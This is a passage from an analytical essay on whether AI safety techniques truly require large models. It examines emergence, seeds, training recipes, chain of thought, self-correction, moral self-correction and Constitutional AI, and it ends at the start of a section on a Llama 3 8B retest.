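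Random variation between training runs may offer another way to reconcile the two sides. Training begins from random parameters, which are set by a number called the seed. Most graphs of performance against scale show one run per size. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small models to add numbers of up to 35 digits, using 200 seeds per size, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes the runs fell into two clusters, one that failed and one that succeeded. The most common result jumped at a certain size, but the share of successful runs mostly grew gradually. The exception was the step from two layers to three, where the first highly successful runs appeared. Three layers was the minimum for high success, well below the size at which most runs succeeded.

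The clusters remained when Zhao and colleagues used a continuous measure, the largest loss on any token of the answer. They found something similar in Qwen2.5, a family of open language models, after resetting the final layers to random values 80 times and training further each time on a mix of news and exam questions. With 10% exam questions in the mix, the 0.5-billion-parameter model split into runs that scored near zero and runs that scored 25% or more. The 1.5-billion-parameter model did about as well as guessing or better every time. The two clusters differed mainly in whether the model had learned to answer in the multiple-choice format. Resetting a few layers is also much less than training from scratch, so these results are weak evidence that safety techniques on large models behave the same way.

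If runs at the same model size vary in whether they succeed, one early failure is weak evidence that the technique needed a more capable model. When 30% of runs at some size would succeed, a single run fails 70% of the time, and three runs all fail about a third of the time. A failure blamed on a weak model might therefore have been bad luck.

Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, looked inside models for the cause. They used Pythia, a set of open models saved throughout training, and compared ten training runs, each with a different random seed, at each of five sizes. On a task of continuing a repeated sequence, all ten runs succeeded at 160 and 410 million parameters, while some runs of smaller models never did. The probability of the correct token, a continuous measure, jumped between one saved copy and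 the next. At the same point in training, the model learned which earlier tokens to draw on. When the researchers inserted that attention pattern into the previous saved copy, they recovered most of the improvement.

This is good evidence that something in the model changes abruptly during training, at a point that varies from seed to seed. Larger models simply learn the task sooner and more often. A sudden change during one training run doesn't imply a sudden change between model sizes. The same caution applies to *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025), which reports that several continuous measures of a model's writing, such as vocabulary and word length, change abruptly at the same time during training.

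Other recent evidence is mixed. Berti's survey describes a study by Gu and colleagues in which models learned facts from invented biographies mixed into web text. Sharp transitions with model size persisted when the researchers measured loss. The survey also reports that Sun and Wang compared thousands of open models on twelve benchmarks and found no sharp transition on any of them. Their result doesn't rule out thresholds, because the models came from many developers who used different training recipes. If each recipe has its own threshold, pooling the models would produce a gradual curve.

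A safety researcher can learn much from a good accuracy curve about whether the technique would have helped on the earlier model. Berti and colleagues report that Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell think no accuracy curve can settle whether an ability is emergent, because emergence requires a simpler internal mechanism that explains the behaviour. That may be right as a definition, but the safety researcher's question is narrower and doesn't depend on whether the ability meets it.

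### When the strict measure is the right one

Strict measures can still be the right choice. Schaeffer and colleagues concede that the best measure depends on what people want from a model, and in safety they often want the whole answer to be right. Suppose a model has to check 30 actions by another system, and one missed attack is enough to cause harm. If it judges each action correctly 95% of the time, it judges all 30 correctly only 21% of the time. An early model with that accuracy was too weak for the job, whatever it scores on a continuous measure such as edit distance.

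That supports a claim about using the technique, but the claims that matter for research policy are usually about whether it could be studied. On sequences of five actions, the same model would make no mistake 77% of the time, which is often enough to compare the technique with a baseline. Researchers could also have calculated what the full task required. To get all 30 judgments right 95% of the time, a model needs a success rate of about 99.83% on each, if errors are independent. Reporting that requirement would have been far more useful than saying "it needs a larger model".

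### Running the check

The check starts from the outputs of the original experiment, for the technique and for its baseline, at every model size.

1. Score the same outputs again with a measure that gives partial credit, such as the share of steps that are right or the probability of the correct answer, and plot the gain over the baseline. Include the score of an uninformed guesser, so that a model that merely becomes less overconfident doesn't appear to be learning. Keep the strict measure on a second graph if the intended use needs whole answers.
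2. Add test items, especially for the small models, until the test could detect the smallest gain that would matter. Testing the technique and the baseline on the same questions helps a lot. If they disagree on 60 out of 1,000 questions, the gain has a standard error of about 0.8 points, against 2.2 for two independent scores near 50%.
3. Report an interval for every gain. Where the technique involves training, repeat it with several seeds and show each run, since an average can conceal two clusters. Few people can afford to pretrain a large model ten times, but repeating the fine-tuning is usually feasible.

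What follows depends on the shape of the new graph.

- If small models show a clear gain once the measure or the test improves, the original threshold was an artefact. Results may still improve with scale, and the small models may still have been unfit for a task that demands perfect answers.
- A gain that passes smoothly from negative to positive supports a threshold for that baseline and that recipe. It gives no support to the claim that the change is abrupt.
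- If the gain stays near zero with narrow intervals and then rises, under both kinds of measure, the measure probably didn't create the threshold. This is the best result for someone who says the early models were too weak, but prompts or training may still explain the rise if they changed along with size.
- Two clusters at the same size mean that small models were unreliable rather than incapable. The useful figure is then the share of runs that succeed at each size.
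- Wide intervals at the small sizes allow no conclusion, even if every small model scored zero.

Sometimes the old outputs no longer exist or were never public. Schaeffer and colleagues couldn't query PaLM, Gopher or Chinchilla, three of the model families with claimed emergent abilities. Researchers can still estimate a rough success rate per step from a published score if they know the length of the answers, as with three-digit addition. But they have to run the old model again to find out whether errors cluster.

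## Separating scale from prompts and training

A threshold that still appears under a different measure may come from training or prompting rather than model size. Developers almost never release a larger model that is otherwise identical to the last one. They also change the training text, train for longer, fine-tune differently and learn to write better prompts, often because an earlier model failed at something.

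### Training on the test task

Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, studied a change in training that is easy to mistake for an effect of scale. "Training on the test task" means using knowledge about an evaluation task while training a model. It differs from training on leaked test questions, because developers can train a model on other four-option exams without including any question from the one used to evaluate it. Some developers mix instructions and answers into the pretraining text, and the developers of Gemma and Llama 3 chose their data partly by how well trial models scored on benchmarks. The researchers consider such practices acceptable, or at least unavoidable.

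They tested 56 base models, meaning models that have had only pretraining, with between 70 million and 70 billion parameters. The tests were the MMLU exam and the GSM8K maths problems. They split the models at November 2023, because developers' reports began to mention such practices at around that time. Then they fitted this equation to the scores:

A = α × max(0, log C − c) + θN + r + ε

Here A is a model's accuracy, C is its pretraining compute, and r is the score from guessing. Scores start to rise above r at compute c, α is how fast they rise after that, and ε is noise. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' average lead at equal compute. This lead was 7.3 percentage points on MMLU and 19.1 on GSM8K.

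The researchers then fine-tuned every model on the same data for each test, using about 100,000 questions from other multiple-choice tests for MMLU and about 600,000 maths problems with solutions for GSM8K. After this, the newer models' lead shrank to half a point on both tests, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Older models improved a lot, often from the level of guessing, while newer ones gained little, as expected if they had already trained on similar material.

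Two further experiments support this reading. In the first, the researchers fine-tuned older models on the practice data. These models outscored the untouched versions by 8.6 points on MMLU and 22.3 on GSM8K, which recreated the gap between newer and older models. The second experiment changed the question format. On ARC and HellaSwag, which usually take the most probable continuation as the model's answer, newer models had no clear lead. When the researchers listed the options and asked for a letter, as MMLU does, newer models led by 12.0 and 11.4 points. Scoring MMLU by continuations instead removed nearly all of the newer models' lead. This suggests that the newer models were mostly better at answering multiple-choice questions and didn't know much more.

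The practice also moved the apparent threshold. When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues fine-tuned the older models with different amounts of practice, MMLU scores rose above guessing at different points.

| Practice questions | Compute at which scores leave chance | Variation explained by a straight line in log compute |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.3 × 10²² | 63% |
| 6,400 | 5.6 × 10²¹ | 80% |
| 16,000 | 1.1 × 10²¹ | 91% |
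| 64,000 | 5.6 × 10²⁰ | 95% |

The threshold fell by a factor of about 23, from roughly the compute of a Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters to that of one with 410 million. The smallest models still had to guess, so a threshold remained, but the jump became much closer to a gradual rise. GSM8K showed a similar pattern. Switching to the Brier score had not removed the jump on MMLU. The thresholds Du and colleagues found on MMLU and GSM8K may also be specific to one training recipe, because all their models learned from the same mix of text.

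### What the adjustment cannot show

The newer models kept part of their lead on harder tests. It fell from 3.6 to 2.4 points on MMLU Pro, which has ten options per question, and from 1.6 to 1.3 on the hardest problems in MATH. The researchers suspect their practice data suited these tests less well. When they cut MMLU Pro to four options, the remaining lead was 1.6 points and no longer significant. Newer models may also be a little better in ways that practice doesn't equalise.

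Finding no significant lead also doesn't show that there is none. In the causal analysis, the newer models' estimated remaining lead on GSM8K was zero, but the standard error was 3.2 points, so a true lead of 6 points would be compatible with the result. The analysis also assumes that fine-tuning a finished model has much the same effect as including similar data in pretraining, and that every model had enough practice that more would make no difference.

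The maths datasets used for practice, MetaMathQA and Orca-Math, consist largely of text that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 generated, so the small models from 2022 caught up partly by learning from much larger ones. This shows that the small models could reach those scores, but not that anyone could have trained them to do so in 2022.

In the first version of their paper, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024) acknowledged that the adjustment takes a lot of computation and that suitable data may not exist for many tasks. For safety techniques, the lack of data is the bigger obstacle. Multiple-choice questions for training are plentiful, but there are few large collections of, say, subtly misleading answers with the flaw marked. The baseline also needs the same fine-tuning as the technique, since fine-tuning may raise both scores without changing the technique's gain over the baseline.

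How strongly to suspect that the recipe caused an early failure depends on the task. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, used about 7,000 model versions to estimate the scores that the best fine-tuned models reach at each level of pretraining compute. On four of six benchmarks, the estimates from earlier models still fitted later ones well. On the hardest MATH problems, later models kept exceeding them. Base models also scored far below the best fine-tuned ones in maths and in following instructions, but close to them on MMLU Pro. An early failure on a maths problem is therefore weak evidence about what the same compute can achieve later. Zhang and colleagues add that a new kind of recipe could also raise the limit on the four stable benchmarks.

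### Crossing scale with recipe

The best design tests the technique at every combination of scale and recipe. With two of each, that makes four experiments. Suppose they give these success rates:

| | Old recipe | New recipe |
|---|---|---|
| Small model | 10% | 45% |
| Large model | 20% | 80% |

These numbers are invented. In practice, people often have only the first and last, the early failure at 10% and the late success at 80%, and want to know how much of the 70-point gain came from scale.

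Enlarging the model first raises success from 10% to 20%, so scale accounts for 10 points of the gain and the recipe for the other 60. Changing the recipe first raises success from 10% to 45%, and the larger model then raises it to 80%, so by this equally correct calculation scale accounts for 35 points.

They disagree because the two changes reinforce each other. The size of this interaction is

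80 − 45 − 20 + 10 = 25 points

The full gain is therefore 10 points from scale alone, 35 from the recipe alone, and 25 that appear only when both change. The table gives no basis for dividing the 25 between them. One could average over the two orders of making the changes, which credits scale with 22.5 points and the recipe with 47.5, but that split is a convention and doesn't help explain the original failure.

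Whether scale made the difference has no single answer here, but more specific questions do. The original experiment probably would not have gone well on a large model, since it would have succeeded 20% of the time. Whether the small model could have used the technique with the later recipe depends on its score under that recipe without the technique. If that score is 30%, the technique works on the small model, and the claim that the model was too weak is false. If it is 45%, the technique gives no gain at that size, even with the later recipe.

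The interaction also depends on how it is measured. A larger model doubles the success rate under the old recipe and multiplies it by 1.8 under the new one, so the ratios show almost no interaction, or even a slight one in the other direction. Publishing all four results with their baselines is therefore better than publishing a single share of credit.

Interactions are hard to measure because they combine the errors of four experiments. With 200 test questions in each experiment, the 25-point interaction in the example has a standard error of about 6 points. An interaction of 10 points would be hard to distinguish from none.

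Testing two model sizes with old and new versions of the data, fine-tuning and prompts would require 16 combinations. Few groups can pretrain the models for that. Testing each combination of prompts and fine-tuning on a few existing models is much cheaper, and it covers changes that people often overlook.

The new recipe also needs adjusting for small models. *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners* (2025) reports that smaller models learned more from short chains of thought than from long ones, and more from a 3-billion-parameter teacher than from a 72-billion-parameter one. Larger models showed the opposite pattern. If researchers develop a recipe on a large model and copy it unchanged to a small one, they may blame the small model's size for a failure caused by the poorly matched recipe.

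### Cheaper evidence

Without the full design, researchers can still use a same-recipe series to fill in one column of the table. That column shows the effect of scale under one recipe, and the effect may be quite different under another. In the invented example, scale would seem to matter little in a series with the old recipe and a lot in a series with the new one.

The missing result can be obtained by retesting the small or old model with the new recipe. If the retest succeeds, that model wasn't too weak, regardless of what helped the later one. A failed retest is less informative, because the recipe may suit large models better or the researchers may have given up early. Some of the most interesting cases are getting harder to retest because OpenAI has withdrawn many of the GPT-3 models that early studies used, though anyone can still download Pythia or T5.

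The reverse test, using the old prompt on a new model, takes little effort but is easy to misread because it reverses only the change of prompt. The new model still has its newer data and fine-tuning, so a success could come from either of those or from its size.

Researchers need to put equal effort into prompts for every model size. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) tried to get a model to reverse a list of five items. Two of the researchers couldn't write a prompt that worked despite their best efforts, but a third wrote one that let the model solve the task perfectly. If only the first two had tried, they might have concluded that the model was too weak. When the task was to track a coin through several flips, success ranged from 71.4% to 99.6% depending on who wrote the worked examples.

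Unequal effort on prompts can be enough to make a technique look as if it needs a large model. Suppose that prompts for some task vary in quality with a standard deviation of 5 points. The best of 20 will score about 9 points above an average one. If researchers try 20 prompts on the large model and one on each small model, the large model gains about 9 points from the extra prompts alone. In a fair comparison, equally skilled people try the same number of prompts on each model size, pick the best on practice questions, and then test it once on new ones. They also search equally hard for baseline prompts.

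### Chain of thought in small models

Chain-of-thought prompting is one of the clearest examples of a technique that was claimed to work only above a certain model size. Wei and colleagues gave models eight worked examples that included the intermediate steps, and compared this with examples that contained only answers. On GSM8K, including the steps raised the accuracy of Google's 540-billion-parameter PaLM from 17.9% to 56.9%. LaMDA's accuracy rose from 6.5% to 14.3% with 137 billion parameters, but fell from 3.2% to 1.6% with 8 billion. The researchers concluded that the method helps only models with around 100 billion parameters or more, and hurts most models below 10 billion.

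Wei and colleagues had reasons to blame weak models. Small models wrote fluent but illogical steps, did arithmetic badly and failed at simple manipulations of symbols. They also often failed to finish with an answer that the scoring program could read, but fine-tuning easily fixes that kind of problem. Wei and colleagues also warn that model size often goes together with other factors, such as training compute.

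Their own results include an exception. UL2, a Google model with 20 billion parameters, improved slightly with a chain of thought on all five sets of maths problems. When a program corrected the arithmetic in its steps, the model's score on one set, MAWPS, rose to 42.7%, against 16.6% for answers without steps. The comparison is a little unfair, since the baseline had no calculator, but the model could evidently set out many of the problems correctly. Part of what it lacked was arithmetic, which a calculator could supply without another 80 billion parameters.

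Later the same year, Magister, Mallinson and colleagues (2022), in *Teaching Small Language Models to Reason*, changed the training instead of the prompt. They had PaLM generate solutions to the GSM8K training problems, gave it the right answers to reduce mistakes, and discarded the solutions that were still wrong. Then they fine-tuned T5, an older Google model with 11 billion parameters, on the rest. Training a small model on a large one's outputs is called distillation. T5 then answered 22.0% of the test problems correctly, or 38.2% with a calculator, compared with 8.1% after fine-tuning on answers alone. A 220-million-parameter version fine-tuned on the solutions matched the 11-billion-parameter version fine-tuned on answers alone.

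This refutes the strong version of the claim, that chain of thought cannot help models below about 100 billion parameters, but the threshold for prompting without fine-tuning could still be real. The small models also had limits that PaLM did not. Magister and colleagues trained T5 to join the last letters of two words, then tested it on three words. It got every answer wrong, while PaLM got 94.8% right from a prompt.

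Distillation shows that a small model can learn a skill, but not that researchers could have developed the technique without a large one. PaLM generated the examples used to train T5, and researchers thought those examples worth generating largely because prompting had worked on PaLM. *Large Language Models Are Reasoning Teachers* (2022) describes a similar method that also depends on very large teacher models, which can generate several different explanations for each problem. A supporter of frontier research can fairly say that a large model was necessary at some stage, though not for every later use.

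Magister and colleagues also fine-tuned T5 on the human-written steps that come with GSM8K, and it scored 19.9%. This was a gain of about 12 points, compared with 14 from PaLM's steps, and slightly better than the result with GPT-3's steps. With a calculator, T5 scored 38.2% after training on PaLM's steps and 27.0% after training on the human ones. So the large teacher helped, but people could have got much of the benefit without it. Wei and colleagues note that researchers had trained models to write intermediate steps as early as 2017.

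By 2026, a threshold of 100 billion parameters no longer holds for maths problems of this kind. Palandye and colleagues' 0.5-billion-parameter model scored between 54% and 64% on GSM8K after reinforcement learning, about the same as PaLM had with prompts and a thousand times as many parameters. The threshold also fails if scale is measured by training compute. Qwen2-0.5B, a typical model of this size from 2024, was trained on 12 trillion tokens, which takes about 3.6 × 10²² operations, compared with roughly 2.5 × 10²⁴ for PaLM. The small models have had far more practice at this kind of problem, so their scores are mainly evidence about the training recipe. *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners* found in 2025 that scale still affects which reasoning chains a model learns from best.

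### Self-correction of reasoning

In self-correction, a model reviews and revises its own answer. It would be an attractive safety method because it needs no human to find each mistake. In the hard version, the model gets no outside help, such as a test result or a hint that the answer is wrong.

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, asked models to answer a question, look for problems in the answer, and answer again. After two rounds on GSM8K, accuracy fell from 75.9% to 74.7% for GPT-3.5 and from 95.5% to 89.0% for GPT-4, which was tested on a sample of 200 questions. Earlier studies had reported gains, but some of them used the correct answer to decide when the model should stop revising. Huang and colleagues also traced a published gain on a writing task to a poor first prompt. Once they put all the requirements into that prompt,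 revision lowered the score from about 82% to 75%.

GPT-4 lost more than GPT-3.5, so these results don't suggest that the technique needed a stronger model. But the two models differ in many ways, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of scale.

Better evidence for the scale explanation came the same year from *Critique Ability of Large Language Models* (Luo, Lin and colleagues, 2023), in which models judged whether answers to 3,000 questions were correct. In maths and on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, small and medium models did about as well as guessing. Only the largest version of Google's PaLM 2 did clearly better, and on code even that version judged only 54% of answers correctly. Larger models were better at judging their own maths answers, but models of every size were near chance on their own TruthfulQA answers. Luo and colleagues suggest that a model's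 wrong answers on TruthfulQA come from false beliefs, which would also mislead the model when it checks those answers.

The technique seems to require an ability that small models lack. However, the researchers tested several model sizes with only one recipe. They used only prompts, and they say that fine-tuning the critic might improve the results.

Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, kept the model the same and changed its training. Before this training, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash answered 52.6% of MATH problems correctly at its first attempt, but only 41.4% after a prompt to correct itself. They then trained it to make two attempts, with a reward for a correct second attempt and an extra reward for turning a wrong answer into a right one. An earlier stage of training kept the first attempts close to the original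 model's, because otherwise the model tended to give its best answer first and not change it. The trained model scored 60.0% at the first attempt and 64.4% at the second.

Training turned an 11-point loss from revision into a 4-point gain without changing the model's size, which is strong evidence against the claim that this particular model was too weak. Before training, the model changed right answers to wrong ones on 15.8% of problems and wrong answers to right ones on 4.6%. Afterwards, those figures were 1.4% and 5.8%. Most of the improvement in self-correction came from leaving right answers alone. The trained model had fewer wrong first answers to fix, so the small rise in fixes somewhat understates its progress, but getting better at finding errors still accounts for only a small part of the result.

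The experiment doesn't show whether scale mattered. Gemini 1.5 Flash was a capable model by the standards of 2022, and much smaller models might gain nothing from the same training. A similar experiment on code used a different model, Gemini 1.0 Pro, so comparing the two results doesn't isolate the effect of model size.

In 2025, DeepSeek reported that its R1 model had begun to recheck and revise its reasoning during reinforcement learning that rewarded correct final answers. Models trained in this way now commonly correct themselves within a single chain of thought, without a separate request. Huang and colleagues' finding still holds for the models and prompts they tested, but is no longer a good guide to what language models can do. It has also become harder to test whether scale alone would have been enough, because the test would need a recent large model without this kind of training,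 and the models companies release in 2026 usually have it.

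## Retesting two claimed thresholds on small models

Researchers have retested two safety techniques that Anthropic associated with large models. One is moral self-correction, in which a model gives less biased answers when told to. Anthropic reported in 2023 that this starts to work at 22 billion parameters, and a university team reported it at 3.8 billion in 2024. The other is Constitutional AI, which researchers have since tried on models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. In both cases, small models did better than a strict parameter threshold would allow. But they had probably used at least as much training compute as the older, larger models, so the techniques may still require a minimum amount of compute.

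### Anthropic's threshold for moral self-correction

In *Ethical-Advice Taker* (2021), Jieyu Zhao and colleagues gave written ethical advice to RoBERTa-large, a 345-million-parameter model, and its answers didn't become less stereotyped. In *The Capacity for Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models* (2023), Ganguli, Askell and colleagues got the opposite result. They suspected that the results differed mainly because their models were much larger and had been trained with human feedback, and possibly because they used a different test.

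The experiment varied both model size and amount of training. Eight models, with 0.81, 1.6, 3.5, 6.4, 13, 22, 52 and 175 billion parameters, were fine-tuned on the same human feedback data and tested at 11 points between 50 and 1,000 training steps. The models are close to a same-recipe series. Each test used three prompts. The first contained only the question, the second added a request for an unbiased answer, and the third also had the model write about how to avoid bias before answering.

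The main test was BBQ, a set of 58,492 multiple-choice questions about nine kinds of social bias. In one question, a grandson and his grandfather try to book a cab by phone, and the model has to say who was uncomfortable with the phone. The text doesn't give the answer, so the correct option is that nobody can tell. The bias score is 0 if the model's answers don't lean towards stereotypes and 1 if every answer follows one.

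Without an instruction, the bias score stayed near 0 up to 22 billion parameters, then rose to about 0.20 in larger models. At 175 billion parameters, asking for an unbiased answer lowered the score by 43%, and doing so with a chain of thought lowered it by 84%.

These figures are weak evidence that small models can't correct themselves, because small models had almost no measured bias to correct. A model can also score 0 while answering badly. Wrong answers that follow a stereotype cancel out wrong answers that go against one, so a model that picked among the three options at random would have a bias score of 0 and an accuracy of 33%. Accuracy is a better measure for small models because it leaves room for improvement. In an appendix, Ganguli and colleagues report that accuracy on these questions rose with model size under all three prompts.

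Their Winogender test is more convincing. The model fills in a missing pronoun in 180 sentences about people in 60 occupations, such as a nurse whose shift is about to end. The researchers then correlate the probability of a female pronoun with the real share of women in each occupation. Without an instruction, this correlation was about 0.6 at every size, so all eight models had the same amount to correct. The instruction lowered it only in models with 22 billion parameters or more. With a chain of thought, the largest model reached a correlation of about 0, mostly by choosing neutral pronouns.

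This is the pattern a threshold claim predicts, and it puts the threshold between 13 and 22 billion parameters for that recipe. But with 60 occupations, a correlation of 0.6 has a standard error of about 0.08, so a modest improvement in the smaller models would be hard to see. The researchers also did only one feedback training run per size, and they say they didn't systematically test other prompt wordings.

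### More training at the same size

In a third test, a law professor asks the model whether to admit a student, and the researchers change only the student's race. Models below 52 billion parameters treated Black and white students about equally with or without an instruction to be fair, so, as on BBQ, the smaller models had little bias to correct. The threshold on this test is therefore 52 billion parameters rather than 22 billion.

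The amount of feedback training made a large difference. After 50 steps, the 175-billion-parameter model was 15 percentage points less likely to admit Black students than white ones, even when the prompt told it to be fair. It treated them equally at about 600 steps, and by 1,000 steps it was 10 points more likely to admit Black students. With a chain of thought, it reached equality at about 200 steps.

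The result moved by 25 points, from failure through success to overcorrection, while the model's size stayed the same. If the researchers had stopped at 50 steps, they could easily have concluded that even 175 billion parameters were too few.

More training also lowered the 175-billion-parameter model's bias score on BBQ with all three prompts, and the drop was largest with the plain instruction. It had no clear effect on Winogender. On the admissions test, training had its greatest effect in models above 22 billion parameters, so scale and training seem to reinforce each other.

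### The lower threshold of 3.8 billion

Liu, Xue and colleagues (2024), in *Smaller Large Language Models Can Do Moral Self-Correction*, tested seven openly available models with prompts that followed Anthropic's. On Winogender and four of BBQ's nine kinds of bias, they measured how often each model gave the right answer or a neutral pronoun. Every model with at least 3.8 billion parameters improved when told to avoid bias. A 1-billion-parameter model got worse, and two smaller ones couldn't answer in the required format. The researchers concluded that the threshold is 3.8 billion parameters.

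The success at 3.8 billion parameters is good evidence against a requirement of 22 billion, but there is much weaker evidence that 3.8 billion is itself a threshold. The two smallest models were versions of GPT-2 from 2019, the 1-billion model was OLMo, the 3.8-billion model was Microsoft's Phi-3, and the three largest were versions of Meta's Llama 2, so something other than size may explain the difference. Even if size does explain it, the threshold could be 1.5 billion, because no model between 1 and 3.8 billion was tested.

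Fine-tuning could explain it just as well. Phi-3 had safety tuning, meaning further training to avoid harmful answers. On BBQ it beat all three Llama 2 models before and after the instruction, although the largest of them has 18 times as many parameters. The models that failed, GPT-2 and the basic version of OLMo, had only pretraining, while those that succeeded had also been trained to follow instructions. Ganguli and colleagues had named following instructions as one of two abilities that self-correction needs, along with understanding concepts such as stereotyping and discrimination.

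Lack of fine-tuning could explain the failure at 1 billion parameters, but not the original threshold, since Anthropic's small models did have feedback training and still didn't improve on Winogender. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that no open family of models covered their whole range of sizes with the same training. The Qwen2.5 family comes close, with base and fine-tuned models from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, so someone could now run this test properly.

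### What the small models needed to be able to do

Liu and colleagues also tested the required abilities by changing the instruction on Winogender. When they specifically instructed the models to avoid stereotypes about the given occupation, the smaller models improved further, but the 70-billion-parameter model, already close to unbiased, changed little. When they instructed the models to use "they", every model with at least 3.8 billion parameters got a perfect score. Clearer instructions may therefore remove part of the apparent need for scale.

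Liu and colleagues also told the models to be biased. The Llama 2 models with 7 and 70 billion parameters got worse on every task, as one would expect of models that follow instructions. Phi-3 got worse on questions about religion and physical appearance, but it became less biased on Winogender, which Liu and colleagues attribute to its safety tuning. Any mention of stereotypes might also make the model more likely to write "they", whether the instruction asks for more bias or less. In that case, its success on Winogender is weak evidence that it understood the request.

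BBQ has a similar problem. On the ambiguous questions, "can't be determined" is always right, so a model that chose this option whenever a prompt mentioned bias would get full marks. BBQ also has versions of these questions in which the text gives the answer. Anthropic's models were most accurate on those without any instruction and least accurate with the instruction and a chain of thought, as would happen if the instruction made them say "can't be determined" too often. The retest used only the ambiguous questions, so it couldn't detect overuse of that answer in small models.

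A later experiment makes the required ability look even less certain. In *Moral Self-correction is Not An Innate Capability in Language Models*, Liu, Qi and colleagues (2024) tested Mistral-7B, an open 7-billion-parameter model, repeating the instruction over several rounds. Its share of unbiased answers rose in all 11 BBQ categories they list, including from 58.6% to 87.0% for age and from 69.4% to 88.1% for disability. But for four of the six biases they examined, self-correction made the model worse at identifying which social group a question stereotyped. The researchers take this as evidence that self-correction relies on shallow associations instead of moral understanding.

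The same experiment undermines another threshold. The 2024 retest had found that a chain of thought helped on every task only at 70 billion parameters, and concluded that smaller models couldn't write useful explanations on moral questions. For Mistral-7B, adding a chain of thought to the instruction improved the final score in 10 of the 11 categories, to 99.3% for age and 97.6% for disability. The exception was religion, where the score fell from 95.7% to 94.9%. The experiment shows that 70 billion parameters aren't necessary, but not why the chain of thought worked this time, since the model and the number of rounds had both changed.

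### Parameters or compute

Phi-3 has less than a fifth as many parameters as Anthropic's 22-billion-parameter model, but it was trained on much more text. To compare their training compute, we need the number of tokens each was trained on. Anthropic's 2023 paper refers to *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021) for details of its models, and the 2021 paper gives a figure of 400 billion training tokens for an earlier series of models. That series included models with 13 and 52 billion parameters but none with 22 billion, so applying the figure to the 22-billion-parameter model is an assumption.

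By the estimate C ≈ 6ND, that model used

6 × 22 billion × 400 billion ≈ 5.3 × 10²² operations

A model with 3.8 billion parameters matches the larger model's training compute after about 2.3 trillion tokens. This version of Phi-3 is usually said to have been trained on 3.3 trillion, which would give it about 1.4 times the larger model's compute. The table adds three other models, using the usual token counts for the open ones.

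| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Training compute | Effect of the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo | 1 billion | 2–3 trillion | 1–2 × 10²² | Worse |
| Anthropic | 13 billion | 400 billion (assumed) | 3.1 × 10²² | No gain on Winogender |
| Anthropic | 22 billion | 400 billion (assumed) | 5.3 × 10²² | Gain |
| Phi-3 | 3.8 billion | 3.3 trillion | 7.5 × 10²² | Gain |
| Llama 2 | 7 billion | 2 trillion | 8.4 × 10²² | Gain |

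Two small models succeed where a 13-billion-parameter model fails, so the retest refutes a general threshold of 22 billion parameters. The results fit a compute threshold rather well, since the failures go up to about 3 × 10²² operations and the successes start at about 5 × 10²².

That fit isn't persuasive yet, because there are only five models from four developers, and OLMo lacked the fine-tuning that the others had. The comparison between Phi-3 and the 22-billion-parameter model also depends heavily on the token count assumed for the larger model. If Anthropic trained it on more than about 570 billion tokens, Phi-3 used less compute and still succeeded.

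Two inexpensive tests would help. The first uses the smallest Qwen2.5 model, which has 0.5 billion parameters. If it was trained on the 18 trillion tokens usually quoted for the family, its training took about 5.4 × 10²² operations, almost exactly the estimate for the 22-billion-parameter model. If its fine-tuned version fails on Winogender, compute alone isn't enough. The second test needs a fine-tuned model whose training took well under 3 × 10²² operations. Pythia's 2.8-billion-parameter model, at about 5 × 10²¹, would be a good candidate once someone had trained it to follow instructions. Success would refute the compute threshold, but failure would be harder to interpret because Pythia's training data also differ.

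### How Constitutional AI works

Constitutional AI requires more of a model than moral self-correction does, because the model has to produce its own training data. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) describes two stages.

The first stage starts with a model trained on human feedback to be helpful but not to avoid harm. Researchers give it a request designed to provoke a harmful answer, such as how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught. The model answers, often harmfully, then criticises its answer using a principle chosen at random from a list of 16, and rewrites it. In the grocery example, the model first recommends stealing small items at busy times, but its first revision advises against theft and mentions food banks. The model repeats the process until it has made four revisions per request. The researchers then fine-tune a pretrained model on the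 revisions, along with ordinary helpful answers so that it stays useful.

In the second stage, the fine-tuned model writes two answers to each harmful request. A feedback model, usually one that has only been pretrained, reads both answers and a principle, then picks the less harmful answer in a multiple-choice question. These choices replace human labels for harm. The researchers combine them with human labels for helpfulness to train a preference model, which then scores the fine-tuned model's answers as in ordinary training from human feedback.

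The technique therefore needs a model that can at least write a useful critique, rewrite an answer, and judge which of two answers is less harmful. A small model might be able to do only some of these, or might need help with only one.

### Size comparisons in the original paper

Bai and colleagues tested how well models could judge answers, using 438 pairs. Larger pretrained models chose the better answer more often, and writing a chain of thought first helped the larger ones significantly. Preference models trained on several hundred thousand human labels still did better, but the researchers forecast from the trend that models above 52 billion parameters would catch up. Larger models were also better at recognising harmful behaviour in conversations and naming the type of harm.

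These results support the weak claim that Constitutional AI improves with scale, but they don't identify a size below which it fails. They measure how well pretrained models judge when prompted, and small models may judge better after some training.

The results for written critiques are more surprising. The researchers compared models that criticised their answers before rewriting them with models that rewrote them directly. Writing a critique first made small models' revisions noticeably less harmful, as scored by a 52-billion-parameter preference model, but made almost no difference for large models. We would expect the opposite pattern if small models were too weak to criticise themselves usefully.

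This comparison is between two versions of the technique, so it doesn't show that the whole procedure works on small models. The preference model's scores also become less reliable at high values, which may have hidden some of the benefit to large models. The critiques may also have helped for some reason other than their accuracy. The researchers read samples from the 52-billion-parameter model and found that its critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, although the revisions were generally less harmful than the original answers. Perhaps writing about harm at all makes a model more careful in the next step, as the word "stereotype" may have done for Phi-3.

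### The retest on Llama 3 8B

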